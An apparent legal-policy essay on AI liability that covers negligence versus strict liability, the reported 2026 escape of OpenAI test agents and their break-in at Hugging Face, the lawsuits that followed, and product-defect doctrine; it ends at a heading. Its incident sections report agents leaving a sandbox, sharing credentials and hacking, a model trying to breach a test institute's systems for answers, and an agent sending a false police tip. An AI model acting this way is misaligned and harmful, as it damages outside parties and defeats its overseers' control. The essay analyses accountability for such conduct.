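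Under English law, a company is not vicariously liable for harm caused by an AI system, even though it gives the system tasks and benefits from its work, as it does with an employee. The law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so the system cannot commit a tort for which the company would be vicariously liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements do not bind the courts, reached this conclusion in a statement summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An employer can still be liable if an employee uses an AI tool carelessly.

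The Taskforce also identifies duties that an organisation cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI system causes harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, the hospital is likely to be liable even if using the system was reasonable.

Outside such duties, replacing a worker with a machine can leave a victim worse off. A warehouse pays if its worker carelessly drops a crate on a visitor's foot, but if a robot drops it, the visitor has to show that a person was careless or that the robot was defective.

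### Who is best placed to judge care

The main economic argument for strict liability comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). Shavell assumes that the law should maximise total benefit minus the cost of precautions and the expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do, so a 3 per cent chance of $100,000 in damage counts as $3,000.

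He looks first at how much care people take, and finds that negligence and strict liability would produce the same precautions if courts knew everything relevant. Suppose a safety barrier would cost a blasting company $1,000 and reduce expected harm by $5,000. Under a negligence rule, a well-informed court would find the company negligent if it did not build the barrier, so the company builds it. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so it builds the barrier because doing so costs less than the harm it prevents.

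In practice, courts know much less than this. To judge care, they need to know which precautions were available, what each would have cost, how much harm it would have prevented and what the defendant did. A court can easily find out whether there was a barrier, but it is much harder to establish how often a driver checked her mirrors, or whether a company should have used a new test the judge has never heard of.

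Under negligence, people have no financial reason to take precautions that courts cannot check. They may also overspend on precautions that courts can check if they fear being misjudged. Shavell writes that under strict liability a court needs to know only how much harm occurred, although he sets aside the problem of proving causation. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, similarly suggested in 1881 that the safest way to secure care may be "to throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

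This argument applies well to opaque AI because it holds even if the developer doesn't understand the system. A developer that pays for accidents can try a precaution and see whether the bills fall. This works for frequent, minor accidents, but not for disasters too rare to show up in the bills.

Shavell's argument covers how often people do something risky as well as how carefully they do it. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and the more they drive, the more pedestrians they hit. Under negligence, a driver who takes proper care pays nothing for these accidents, so she has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip. To judge whether the trip was worth making, a court would have to decide how many miles each person ought to drive, or how much each industry ought to produce, and Shavell doubts that courts can do that. The same problem affects anything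 else that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as how much a company spends on safety research.

Strict liability leads businesses to include the harm they cause in their prices. If taxi firms have to pay for every pedestrian their drivers injure, fares go up and people take fewer taxis. The choice of liability rule matters less when the victims are customers who know the risk, since they, unlike pedestrians, can take it into account before they buy.

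### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to use a delivery robot for a year. Without precautions, the robot's expected harm to passers-by is £10,000. A speed limiter costs £3,000 and reduces the expected harm to £4,000. The deliveries are worth £5,000 to the company.

Under negligence, the company fits the limiter, because paying 3 is better than being liable for 10. It then owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it gains 2 and uses the robot. But passers-by suffer expected harm of 4, so society loses 2. Under strict liability, the company must pay that 4 as well. It would lose 2 by using the robot, so it leaves it in the warehouse.

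Now suppose the staff who monitor the robot's cameras could watch more closely. This would cost 1 and reduce the expected harm from 4 to 2, but no court could tell afterwards how closely they had been watching. Under negligence, the company would get nothing back for this spending, but under strict liability it would save 2.

Even if staff watched the robot more closely, the precautions and the remaining harm would total 6, so a strictly liable company still would not use a robot whose deliveries are worth 5. If the deliveries were worth 8, the company would use the robot under either rule, but only strict liability would give it a reason to make its staff watch closely.

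| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliveries worth 5** | Uses the robot with the limiter | Does not use the robot |
| Company's gain | 2 | 0 |
| Society's gain | −2 | 0 |
| **Deliveries worth 8** | Uses the robot with the limiter | Uses the robot with the limiter and closer attention |
| Company's gain | 5 | 2 |
| Society's gain | 1 | 2 |

The example assumes that the company can afford to pay and that every victim can prove the robot caused the injury. If only half of them could prove it, closer attention would save the company 1 instead of 2. That is no more than the attention costs, so the company would have no reason to bother. Strict liability therefore gives companies less incentive to take care when victims have trouble proving causation.

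### Objections to strict liability

Businesses often complain that strict liability discourages useful activities. In the example, strict liability did keep a robot off the streets. Shavell would reply that this robot would have cost society more than it was worth, so the company was right not to use it.

The complaint is more convincing when an activity also benefits people who do not pay for it. Suppose a blasting job does $5,000 of harm but brings the town $1,000 in benefits that the blasting company cannot charge for. The net harm is $4,000, but a strictly liable company has to cover $5,000, so it will do too few jobs. Shavell proposes paying the company a $1,000 subsidy. This works in theory, but a court deciding an injury claim cannot grant one. Shavell accepts that without the subsidy, either rule could turn out better, depending on the size of the harm and the benefits. This seems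 a good reason to be cautious about strict liability for technologies that bring large benefits to outsiders. Cvetković adds that the cost could deter small companies from developing AI and leave the field to large ones.

Others think it unfair to make people pay when they did nothing wrong. But a court can order compensation under strict liability without finding that the defendant behaved badly. The victim has usually done nothing wrong either, so if the defendant doesn't pay, another blameless person bears the loss.

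Simons finds two good reasons in the Restatement for choosing the defendant. The first is that the risk is one-sided. A man who keeps a tiger endangers his neighbours far more than they endanger him, whereas drivers endanger one another about equally. The second is that the benefit is one-sided, because the man enjoys having the tiger and his neighbours do not. The second reason also helps to explain *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), in which a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm. This was a reasonable way to save the ship, but its owner had to pay for the damage to the dock.

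Simons admits that it is hard to say who benefits from an activity. Blasting makes buildings cheaper for everyone, while a family's dog does little for anyone outside the household. Yet the Restatement imposes strict liability for blasting but not for an apparently peaceable dog. One-sided risk seems the stronger of the two reasons, although it also depends on which groups one compares.

Strict liability may also give victims less reason to be careful, since they expect compensation. The Restatement partly addresses this by reducing a careless victim's damages according to her share of the responsibility. That gives a pedestrian a reason not to run into traffic, but probably no reason to wear reflective clothing or walk less at night. Shavell proves that no liability rule can give both sides ideal incentives, because that would require the injurer and the victim each to bear the whole loss.

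He thinks the injurer's behaviour usually matters more than the victim's. People have good reason to avoid being hit by a car, whatever compensation they might get. Victims of blasting or escaped tigers are usually going about their lives and could sensibly do little more to avoid harm. The argument is weaker for damage to property, as he acknowledges, and weaker still when the victim controls much of the risk. A business that gives an AI agent access to all its files and keeps no backups could have prevented most of its loss cheaply.

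Strict liability may also teach people little about what went wrong, since nobody at the trial has to examine how careful the defendant was. Shavell counts leaving out that question as an advantage because it often makes trials cheaper. But in a negligence case, the two sides at least have to argue about what the defendant should have done.

A company that has to pay for harm has a strong reason to investigate it, and has better access to the evidence than anyone else. But it has no reason to share what it learns, so its competitors may have the same accident. It may also prefer to spend money on avoiding liability instead of preventing accidents. *Precaution v. avoidance* finds that negligence is the better rule when injurers can invest in avoiding liability as well as in taking care. A careful company has no liability to avoid under negligence, but under strict liability it still has to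 pay for the harm it causes. A strictly liable company that runs an opaque system might save more by keeping fewer logs than by preventing accidents. Legislators would therefore need to require logs and accident reports separately, whichever liability rule they chose.

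## Whether AI developers and deployers should be strictly liable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. Under American law, Hugging Face would probably have a good negligence claim if not for the kind of loss it suffered. A claim under current strict liability law would probably fail for the same reason.

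### The incident under negligence

Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the break-in, and that the law allows compensation for the resulting loss.

The lack of care is the easiest part to argue. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used OpenAI's own disclosures to piece together a timeline:

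- **26 May:** An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet in ways the rules forbid, but nobody stops the test.
- **27 June:** A monitoring alert leads staff to a message board where about 1,200 agents are exchanging discoveries and login details. Staff advise that there is no need to stop.
- **5 July:** Another alert shows that agents have gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI makes partial fixes and resumes the tests on 7 July.
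- **10 to 13 July:** About 700 agents take part in the break-in at Hugging Face.
- **29 July:** OpenAI finds a last copy of the models still running, nine days after confirming that they were involved.

Without knowing why the agents behaved as they did, a court could ask whether a careful company would have resumed the tests on 7 July. It could also assess causation without that knowledge. The break-in began three days after the restart, so Hugging Face could argue that it would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the tests switched off. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues want investigators to start from decisions like the one to resume the tests. They warn that asking why the model misbehaved helps the company present the incident as something new that nobody could have expected.

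OpenAI has said that it is being singled out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That argument would be a weak defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeal court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. It is also hard to call a danger unforeseeable if every lab knows about it.

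The claim depends on good records, and most of them came from the defendant, OpenAI. The other main accounts are from Hugging Face and from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations whose joint report did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. If OpenAI had logged or published less, Hugging Face might have been unable to show that anyone had ignored a warning.

The type of loss is a bigger problem. In negligence cases, courts award damages much more readily for injuries and damaged property than for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost only income after a huge gas leak. Hugging Face's costs, such as investigating the break-in and replacing login details, are probably purely financial too.

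### The incident under strict liability

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to show that the tests were abnormally dangerous, not that resuming them was careless. Abnormally dangerous means that the tests were uncommon and carried a highly significant risk of physical harm even with reasonable care.

The tests were probably uncommon enough to meet the condition that Shavell criticises. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Few companies could run anything similar, but a shop that uses an agent to answer its email is doing something ordinary. The condition would therefore tend to allow strict liability for the labs but not for their customers, at least until large tests become common too.

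It is harder to say whether the danger remains when everyone is careful. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, argues that it does, because models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and their safeguards are bound to be imperfect. He compares this to blasting, where debris can land somewhere unexpected whatever precautions the crew takes.

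The evidence of negligence weakens this comparison. If OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by acting on its own alerts, the incident shows only what happens when a lab is careless. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. A claimant can argue both negligence and strict liability, but each fact that helps prove negligence also helps OpenAI argue that the activity is safe when done properly.

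Other incidents offer some support for Porcaro. He notes that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, one model tried to breach the institute's systems to find the answers to an impossible task. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But neither example shows how much danger would remain with good precautions, and the rule depends on that remaining danger.

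Even if Hugging Face succeeded on this point, it would probably lose because, as Porcaro acknowledges, courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten injury or property damage, not financial loss or data theft. He thinks they might extend it, especially where an attack on computers also threatens physical harm. A witness at the Senate hearing described an attack of this kind, in which someone used an AI system against a water company in Monterrey, Mexico. Liu reports that the AI pointed the attacker to the network that controls the company's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but none worked because the company had replaced the default ones.

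Extending the rule to every financial loss could make a developer liable for far more than the cost of repairing what its agents did. If a break-in by OpenAI's agents took Hugging Face offline for a week, thousands of companies that rely on it might lose money, and so might their customers. A legislature could limit OpenAI's liability by letting the owner of the system recover its own investigation and repair costs without proving negligence, while requiring everyone else to prove it.

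### The lawsuits

Neither of the two main lawsuits over the incident relies on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, and neither is mainly about compensating Hugging Face.

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, alleging that it broke California's computer crime law. The law forbids knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant". LASST wants an order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking money. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit", though it accepts that the breach was serious.

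California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers or interferes with the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, misled the public about how closely it supervised the tests, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face contacted it. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

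OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on either side's account.

Unlike a claim for damages, a nuisance claim lets a judge order a company to stop doing something dangerous before it hurts anyone else. But to write the order, the judge has to decide which precautions the company should take, a decision strict liability was supposed to spare the courts.

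Florida has included a strict liability claim in a different case, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the state alleges harm to minors and cites allegations that the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University used the chatbot. The ten counts also include negligence and public nuisance, so the state could win without the court deciding whether strict liability applies.

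### Whether the company can blame the AI

OpenAI can no longer defend itself in California by arguing that its AI caused harm autonomously. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has denied that defence to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system. LASST relies on this law.

The section doesn't make anyone strictly liable. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and other people's share of the fault. In LASST's case, the word "knowingly" in the computer crime law may matter more. OpenAI can't blame its agents, but it can argue that it knew only of a risk, not of any break-in. LASST could answer that by 7 July the company knew its agents were already breaking into systems, though those systems were OpenAI's own.

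A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false answers in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as the company's own statements, "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) treats the ruling as part of an old argument about whether internet companies are like telephone companies, which are not responsible for what people say on the line, or like newspapers, which are responsible for what they print.

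This approach suits opaque systems because a court can compare a summary with the facts without asking how the model produced it. It also avoids the gap that vicarious liability leaves for software, because a court that treats the statement as Google's own doesn't need to find a second wrongdoer.

The approach is harder to apply to actions. A false statement about someone is wrong whoever makes it, but deleting a file may be a crime, a mistake or what the customer wanted. One solution is to judge the action as if an employee had done it. If a warehouse robot drops a crate on a visitor's foot, the court would ask whether a worker who handled the crate in the same way would have been careless. If so, the warehouse would pay, even if its managers had done nothing wrong and nobody could explain the robot's movements.

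This rule would be narrower than strict liability, since the company would not pay for accidents that a careful worker might also have had. It would easily cover the Hugging Face break-in, because an employee who did the same thing would have had no excuse. It would work less well for tasks that no person could do, such as spotting a pattern in a million medical scans, because the system could not be compared with a careful worker.

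### Liability instead of new rules

The day after LASST sued, senators discussed the incident at a hearing on "rogue" AI. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

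Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a more limited proposal at the hearing, urging lawmakers to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He thinks existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive practices may apply to the OpenAI incident, but expects years of confusing case law if Congress leaves the question to the courts.

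Ohm's proposal would spare victims from proving that an activity was uncommon or abnormally dangerous. But it would probably not have helped Hugging Face, whose break-in was the hearing's main example, unless Congress defined critical infrastructure to include companies that host AI models. The proposal may be a sensible place to start, since deaths and power cuts are the harms people fear most. But it would leave out unauthorized access to systems and data, the kind of harm that agents have so far been reported to cause most often.

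The Trump administration also favors liability, but as an alternative to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle (2026), *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland (2026)) reports that legal experts doubt whether that law is strong enough. Few precedents settle how careful an AI company has to be or who pays when an agent causes harm. Anthropic has itself warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs (2026)).

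The doubts seem justified, because existing law mostly relies on negligence, and neither negligence nor strict liability deals well with stolen data. Someone who wants companies to pay for any harm their AI causes is asking for a new law, even if they don't call it regulation.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. Marcus (2026) contends in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* that liability is pointless without suitable regulation. "Pointless" is too strong, because a company that expects to pay damages has some reason to be careful even without a regulator. But liability does nothing about near misses. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The applications were incomplete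 and the tip went into a spam folder or something similar, so there was no harm to compensate. The incidents could still have warned other labs, but Anthropic discovered and reported them only months later.

The White House responded by telling AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately. So even an administration that prefers liability to new rules found it needed a reporting requirement.

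### The case for strict liability, and its costs

Porcaro's main argument, like Shavell's, is that strict liability spares courts from judging whether a defendant took enough care, which in an AI case could mean working through cutting-edge research. He also thinks that large damages would do more to improve safeguards than voluntary meetings between companies and officials. The law professor Gabriel Weil has similarly argued since 2024 that the law should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

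This argument is stronger for incidents without an alarm than for the Hugging Face incident, where a jury needs no research training to understand that someone ignored one. Suppose a lab follows every published safety practice, and its agents still find a way into a hospital's records. To prove negligence, the hospital would have to identify a precaution that the lab's own researchers had missed. Under strict liability, the lab would pay and would have a reason to look for that precaution itself.

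Deven Desai, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that strict liability would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to make fortunes from the technology. Hugging Face's customers did not choose to take part in OpenAI's experiment and had little to gain from it. This fairness argument is weaker for a business that buys an agent, benefits from the savings and then complains about the agent's mistakes.

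The critics' best argument concerns open models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, lists damage to open-source AI among the drawbacks of strict liability. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and charge enough to cover accidents. A developer that releases a model for free can do none of these things once people have copies. If it had to pay for all the harm those people caused, it would probably stop releasing models. Researchers and small companies would then lose tools that bring them large benefits, for which the developer never charged.

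Supporters of strict liability can reply that the developer's loss of control is part of the danger, so a company that cannot recall a model should think harder before releasing it. Altman has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models, although OpenAI competes with those models and would gain from rules that restricted them.

Both sides seem partly right, and the best answer probably depends on what the model can do. Strict liability for a small translation model would discourage something useful to prevent very little harm. For a model that can break into well-defended systems, the harm to strangers could easily exceed the benefits the developer can't charge for. A legislature could apply strict liability only to models above some threshold on tests of dangerous abilities, though it would have to revise the threshold often.

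Kahn also mentions the risk that strict liability will push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a law firm's misuse of its model might prefer to offer legal services itself, so that it controls how the model is used and keeps all the revenue. That could make accidents rarer, but a few developers would control more of the economy. Developers would have less reason to enter these markets if customers had to pay for their own mistakes.

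Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that slowing development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Senator Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. They were discussing safeguards in general, but Peters's concern also applies to liability if it slows American labs. But strict liability does not forbid any activity, so a lab whose work is worth more than the harm it does can pay for the harm and continue.

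### Developer, deployer and user

The Hugging Face case is unusually simple because OpenAI built the models, ran them and set their task. Similarly, Google built and ran the system that wrote its summaries. In most cases, several parties shape what an AI system does.

Suppose a developer sells access to a model, and a software company uses it to build an agent for managing business records. An employee at a furniture shop tells the agent to "clear out the old suppliers". The agent deletes files on a supplier's computer, which costs the supplier $100,000 to fix. The developer could have trained the model to ask before deleting anything, the software company could have denied it permission to delete other people's files, and the employee could have given a clearer instruction. Nobody can tell which of these factors most influenced what the model did.

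Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either, and the two would then divide the cost. If this rule applied to all three parties in the example, the supplier could collect the full $100,000 from the developer. If a court put the developer's share at 50 per cent, the software company's at 40 and the shop's at 10, the developer could then claim $40,000 from the software company and $10,000 from the shop. If the software company had gone bankrupt, the developer would lose that $40,000. Without joint liability, the supplier would bear that loss.

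This arrangement is attractive for opaque systems because the victim doesn't have to find out whose contribution produced the act. The companies, which have the logs, contracts and engineers, have to argue about that among themselves. Their dispute may still be expensive, and its outcome may depend on guesswork. A court could make it easier to resolve by asking what each party could have done to prevent the harm, a question it can often answer without knowing why the model acted as it did.

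Making deployers pay for all damage would give developers too little reason to fix problems that affect everyone, although it would be simpler, since victims can usually find the business whose agent harmed them. Suppose a change to a model would cost its developer $1 million and save each of 10,000 deployers $200 a year in accident costs. The combined savings would cover the cost in six months. But no deployer would fund the change alone, and the developer would gain from it only if customers could tell that the model was safer and would pay more for it. Small deployers are in a particularly poor position because they can't inspect the model or negotiate much with the company that sells it.

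If the developer pays for all the harm an AI agent causes, deployers have less reason to spend money on preventing it. Deployers decide which files the agent can open, whether anyone checks its work and whether there are backups. The developer could charge careless customers more, but it often can't tell who they are.

Liability is harder to assign when a user intends the harm. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. The person who attacked the Monterrey utility should clearly pay if anyone can find him, but attackers are often anonymous, abroad or poor. A developer that hosts the model can sometimes detect an attack in progress, so there is a case for making it compensate the victim if it fails to detect one. That case is weaker if the attacker disguised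 each request as routine maintenance or ran a copy of an open model on his own computer.

A reasonable compromise for harm to outsiders would be to hold the deployer and the company hosting the model jointly and strictly liable, and to let them recover from a user who caused the harm on purpose. Ordinary users who gave a vague instruction would pay only if they were negligent. The companies could agree in advance on how to split the cost, but their contract should not reduce what the victim can claim. A powerful developer could still insist that small deployers accept a contract passing every loss to them, so legislators might also need to restrict such terms.

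## Product liability: when the failure itself proves the defect

American courts hold manufacturers strictly liable for injuries their products cause, but only if the product was defective. A defect may be hard to prove when nobody understands how the product works, but in some cases a jury may infer it from the accident.

### From a falling barrel to strict liability

A man named Byrne was walking past Boadle's warehouse in Liverpool when a barrel of flour fell from an upper window and hit him. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), the court let the jury infer negligence anyway, because barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, and Boadle controlled the warehouse. Lawyers call this kind of inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

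In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), California's Supreme Court applied the same rule in favor of Gladys Escola, a waitress, after a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in her hand. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but thought negligence was the wrong basis. He wanted strict liability for defective products, partly because the public could no longer judge manufacturing processes, which he described as "either inaccessible to or beyond the ken of the general public" (quoted in Lawfare). Strict product liability therefore began partly as a response to opacity, although the factory was opaque only to outsiders.

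Traynor's view became California law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool when a piece of wood flew out of it and hit his forehead. Traynor, now writing for the whole court, held that a manufacturer that sells a product knowing buyers will not inspect it for defects is strictly liable if a defect injures someone.

Two years later the American Law Institute, the body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes the Restatements, published a similar rule as section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. Under the section, a seller is strictly liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. The official comments define that danger by what an ordinary consumer would expect, and the consumer expectations test comes from this definition. Most states adopted section 402A.

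### Three kinds of defect

The Institute's Third Restatement (1998) distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect:** the product departs from its intended design, like a car that leaves the factory with a loose brake line.
- **Design defect:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- **Warning defect:** reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

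Only liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. To decide whether a design or warning was defective, a court has to compare what the company did with what it reasonably could have done, which is close to asking whether it was negligent.

Software rarely has manufacturing defects, because every copy is normally identical. If a corrupted download makes one car brake late, that car departs from its design, but if every car with the same software brakes late in the rain, the problem is the design. A neural network's intended design is less clear, since nobody chose its individual parameters.

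### Inferring a defect from the failure

Claimants usually have to identify a specific defect. Judge Porter (2026), in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, sets out the exception, the malfunction doctrine in section 3 of the Third Restatement. A jury may infer that a defect caused the harm if the claimant proves two things about the accident.

The first condition is that accidents of this kind ordinarily result from a product defect. A coffee maker that catches fire while making coffee meets this condition, but a car that slides off an icy road does not, because cars without defects do that too.

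The second is that a defect present when the product was sold at least contributed to the accident. The claimant does not have to rule out every other explanation, such as misuse, wear or bad repairs, but she has to show that an original defect was the most likely cause. She can use the product's age, similar accidents involving the same product, and expert evidence about possible causes. In 2007 a federal appeals court left a jury to decide a claim about the power cord of a coffee maker that its owner had used only once.

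Neither condition requires anyone to explain how the product failed. The fault in the coffee maker could have been in the cord, the switch or the heating element, but if the manufacturer is responsible for all three, it does not matter which one started the fire.

Large awards can depend on this inference. In 2017 Robert Hetsler's modified Ford Mustang exploded in Florida and severely burned him. Experts never established the cause, though one theory was that leaking brake fluid had ignited. Ford suggested that he had been smoking. In 2024 a jury awarded him $103 million after the judge instructed it on Florida's version of the malfunction doctrine, which dates from a 1981 case against the appliance maker Maytag.

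An appeal court upheld the award in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (2026). It held that Ford's lawyers had failed to show an error and had left out testimony that hurt their argument. It did not decide whether the trial judge had been right to use the doctrine, so the case is weak authority for using it when the facts are as unclear as they were here. Hetsler first said he had been asleep in the car and later said he had been driving.

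### Where the inference stops

The malfunction doctrine helps a plaintiff prove a defect, but not that the defect caused a particular injury. Beglinger (2019) describes a patient, Roland Mracek, whose surgeon had to finish an operation with ordinary instruments after trouble with a da Vinci surgical robot. Mracek was left with daily pain and erectile dysfunction, and sued the robot's maker under the malfunction doctrine. He lost because he had no expert evidence connecting the robot's failure to his injuries, which can also follow from this kind of surgery when the equipment works.

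Known risks are another obstacle to inferring a defect from a failure. In *Black v. DJO Global* (2021), a patient said that electrical stimulation therapy had burned her. Someone had thrown away the pad, and she had no independent expert (FDLI, *Black v. DJO Global, Inc*, 2022). Idaho's Supreme Court refused to infer a defect because burns were a known risk even when the product performed as intended (JD Supra, *A Bridge Too Far*). An AI company could make the same argument about any kind of error it has disclosed.

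*Coates* may be an even bigger problem for people harmed by AI. In 2016, Millentine Coates was driving her 2002 Ford Explorer in the US Virgin Islands when, she says, its airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The airbag computer recorded neither event, and nobody could explain why. Her expert recommended taking the computer apart, but nobody did.

The appeal court ruled against Coates in August 2026 on two grounds. First, the car was 14 years old and had been through three owners and several accidents and repairs, so the fault could easily have developed after Ford sold it. This should be less of a problem for AI claimants, because software does not wear out, although updates can change it. Second, the court held that Coates could not use the malfunction doctrine at all, because the car had survived and her experts could inspect it.

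An AI model is nearly always intact after an accident it causes. The developer has a copy, and a court can order the developer to give the claimant's experts access to it. If courts followed *Coates* strictly, a claimant might have to find a specific defect among billions of parameters because the model had not been lost.

Coates made a similar point when she called the missing data the "functional equivalent of destruction". Porter was unconvinced, partly because Coates had not used the evidence she still had. A claimant whose experts had examined a model thoroughly and still could not explain its behaviour would have a better argument. The doctrine is meant to help people who cannot get direct evidence through no fault of their own, and a model they cannot understand leaves them no better off than a car that burned to the ground. But Porter also wrote that Coates was "theoretically capable"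 of proving a defect, and a developer would probably say the same of anyone with access to its model.

Courts are split on whether a claimant can use the doctrine when the product is still available. *Coates* is only a prediction of what the Virgin Islands' highest court would decide, so state courts are free to disagree. The EU has avoided some of this uncertainty by writing presumptions of defect into legislation.

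### Safer designs and consumer expectations

A claimant who cannot use the malfunction doctrine usually has to attack the design. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. Rafael Trejo died when his Ford Excursion rolled over. His wife presented evidence that Ford could have reinforced the roof for $70, with 70 pounds of added weight. Ford disputed that this was feasible and argued that Trejo had died before a stronger roof could have made any difference (CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*).

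In Trejo's case an engineer could point to the missing metal. The equivalent for a driving model might be different training data, a second type of sensor, or a rule that slows the car when the model's confidence is low. Assessing these alternatives requires evidence about the inside of the system, and the developer has most of it. National Law Review notes that some developers may argue this kind of analysis does not fit generative AI at all, because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming.

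A claimant can show that one design is safer than another by comparing their results. If version 8 of a driving model crashes half as often as version 7 on the same roads, it is probably the safer design, even if nobody can explain how either version works. The claimant also has to show that version 8 would have avoided her crash, but her experts may be able to test this by running it on the car's recorded sensor data. Her case is harder if no version 8 exists, because she then has to persuade a jury that the developer could have built a safer one.

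Claimants are also starting to argue that opacity is itself a design defect. Frank Ramos, a defence lawyer writing in the insurance-industry magazine CLM, thinks this theory "has real teeth", because an expert could propose an interpretable model as the reasonable alternative. He replies that interpretable models are not always available, and that one which misses a tumour is not a reasonable alternative to an opaque model that finds it. This is a good answer when an interpretable model would be less accurate, but the company should have to prove that it would be. The claimant would also have to show that opacity contributed to the injury, for example because a doctor would have spotted the model's mistake if she had seen which part of the scan it relied on.

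Under the consumer expectations test, the jury decides whether the product was more dangerous than its users would expect. The plaintiff does not have to prove that a safer design was possible, so the test suits products that nobody can explain. But it gives the jury little guidance when people have no clear expectations of the product.

States combine the two tests in different ways. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt the Third Restatement and let claimants use either test. In 2016, the Connecticut Supreme Court described a "modified" consumer expectations test. Under it, the jury weighs risks and benefits to decide what consumers would expect, and the claimant does not have to offer an alternative design. According to NYU Law's *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts now use some mixture of the two tests. Peck, writing in the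 *Hastings Law Journal*, predicts that the requirement to prove an alternative design will not last long once most products are connected to the internet and updated remotely.

### One crash, three tests

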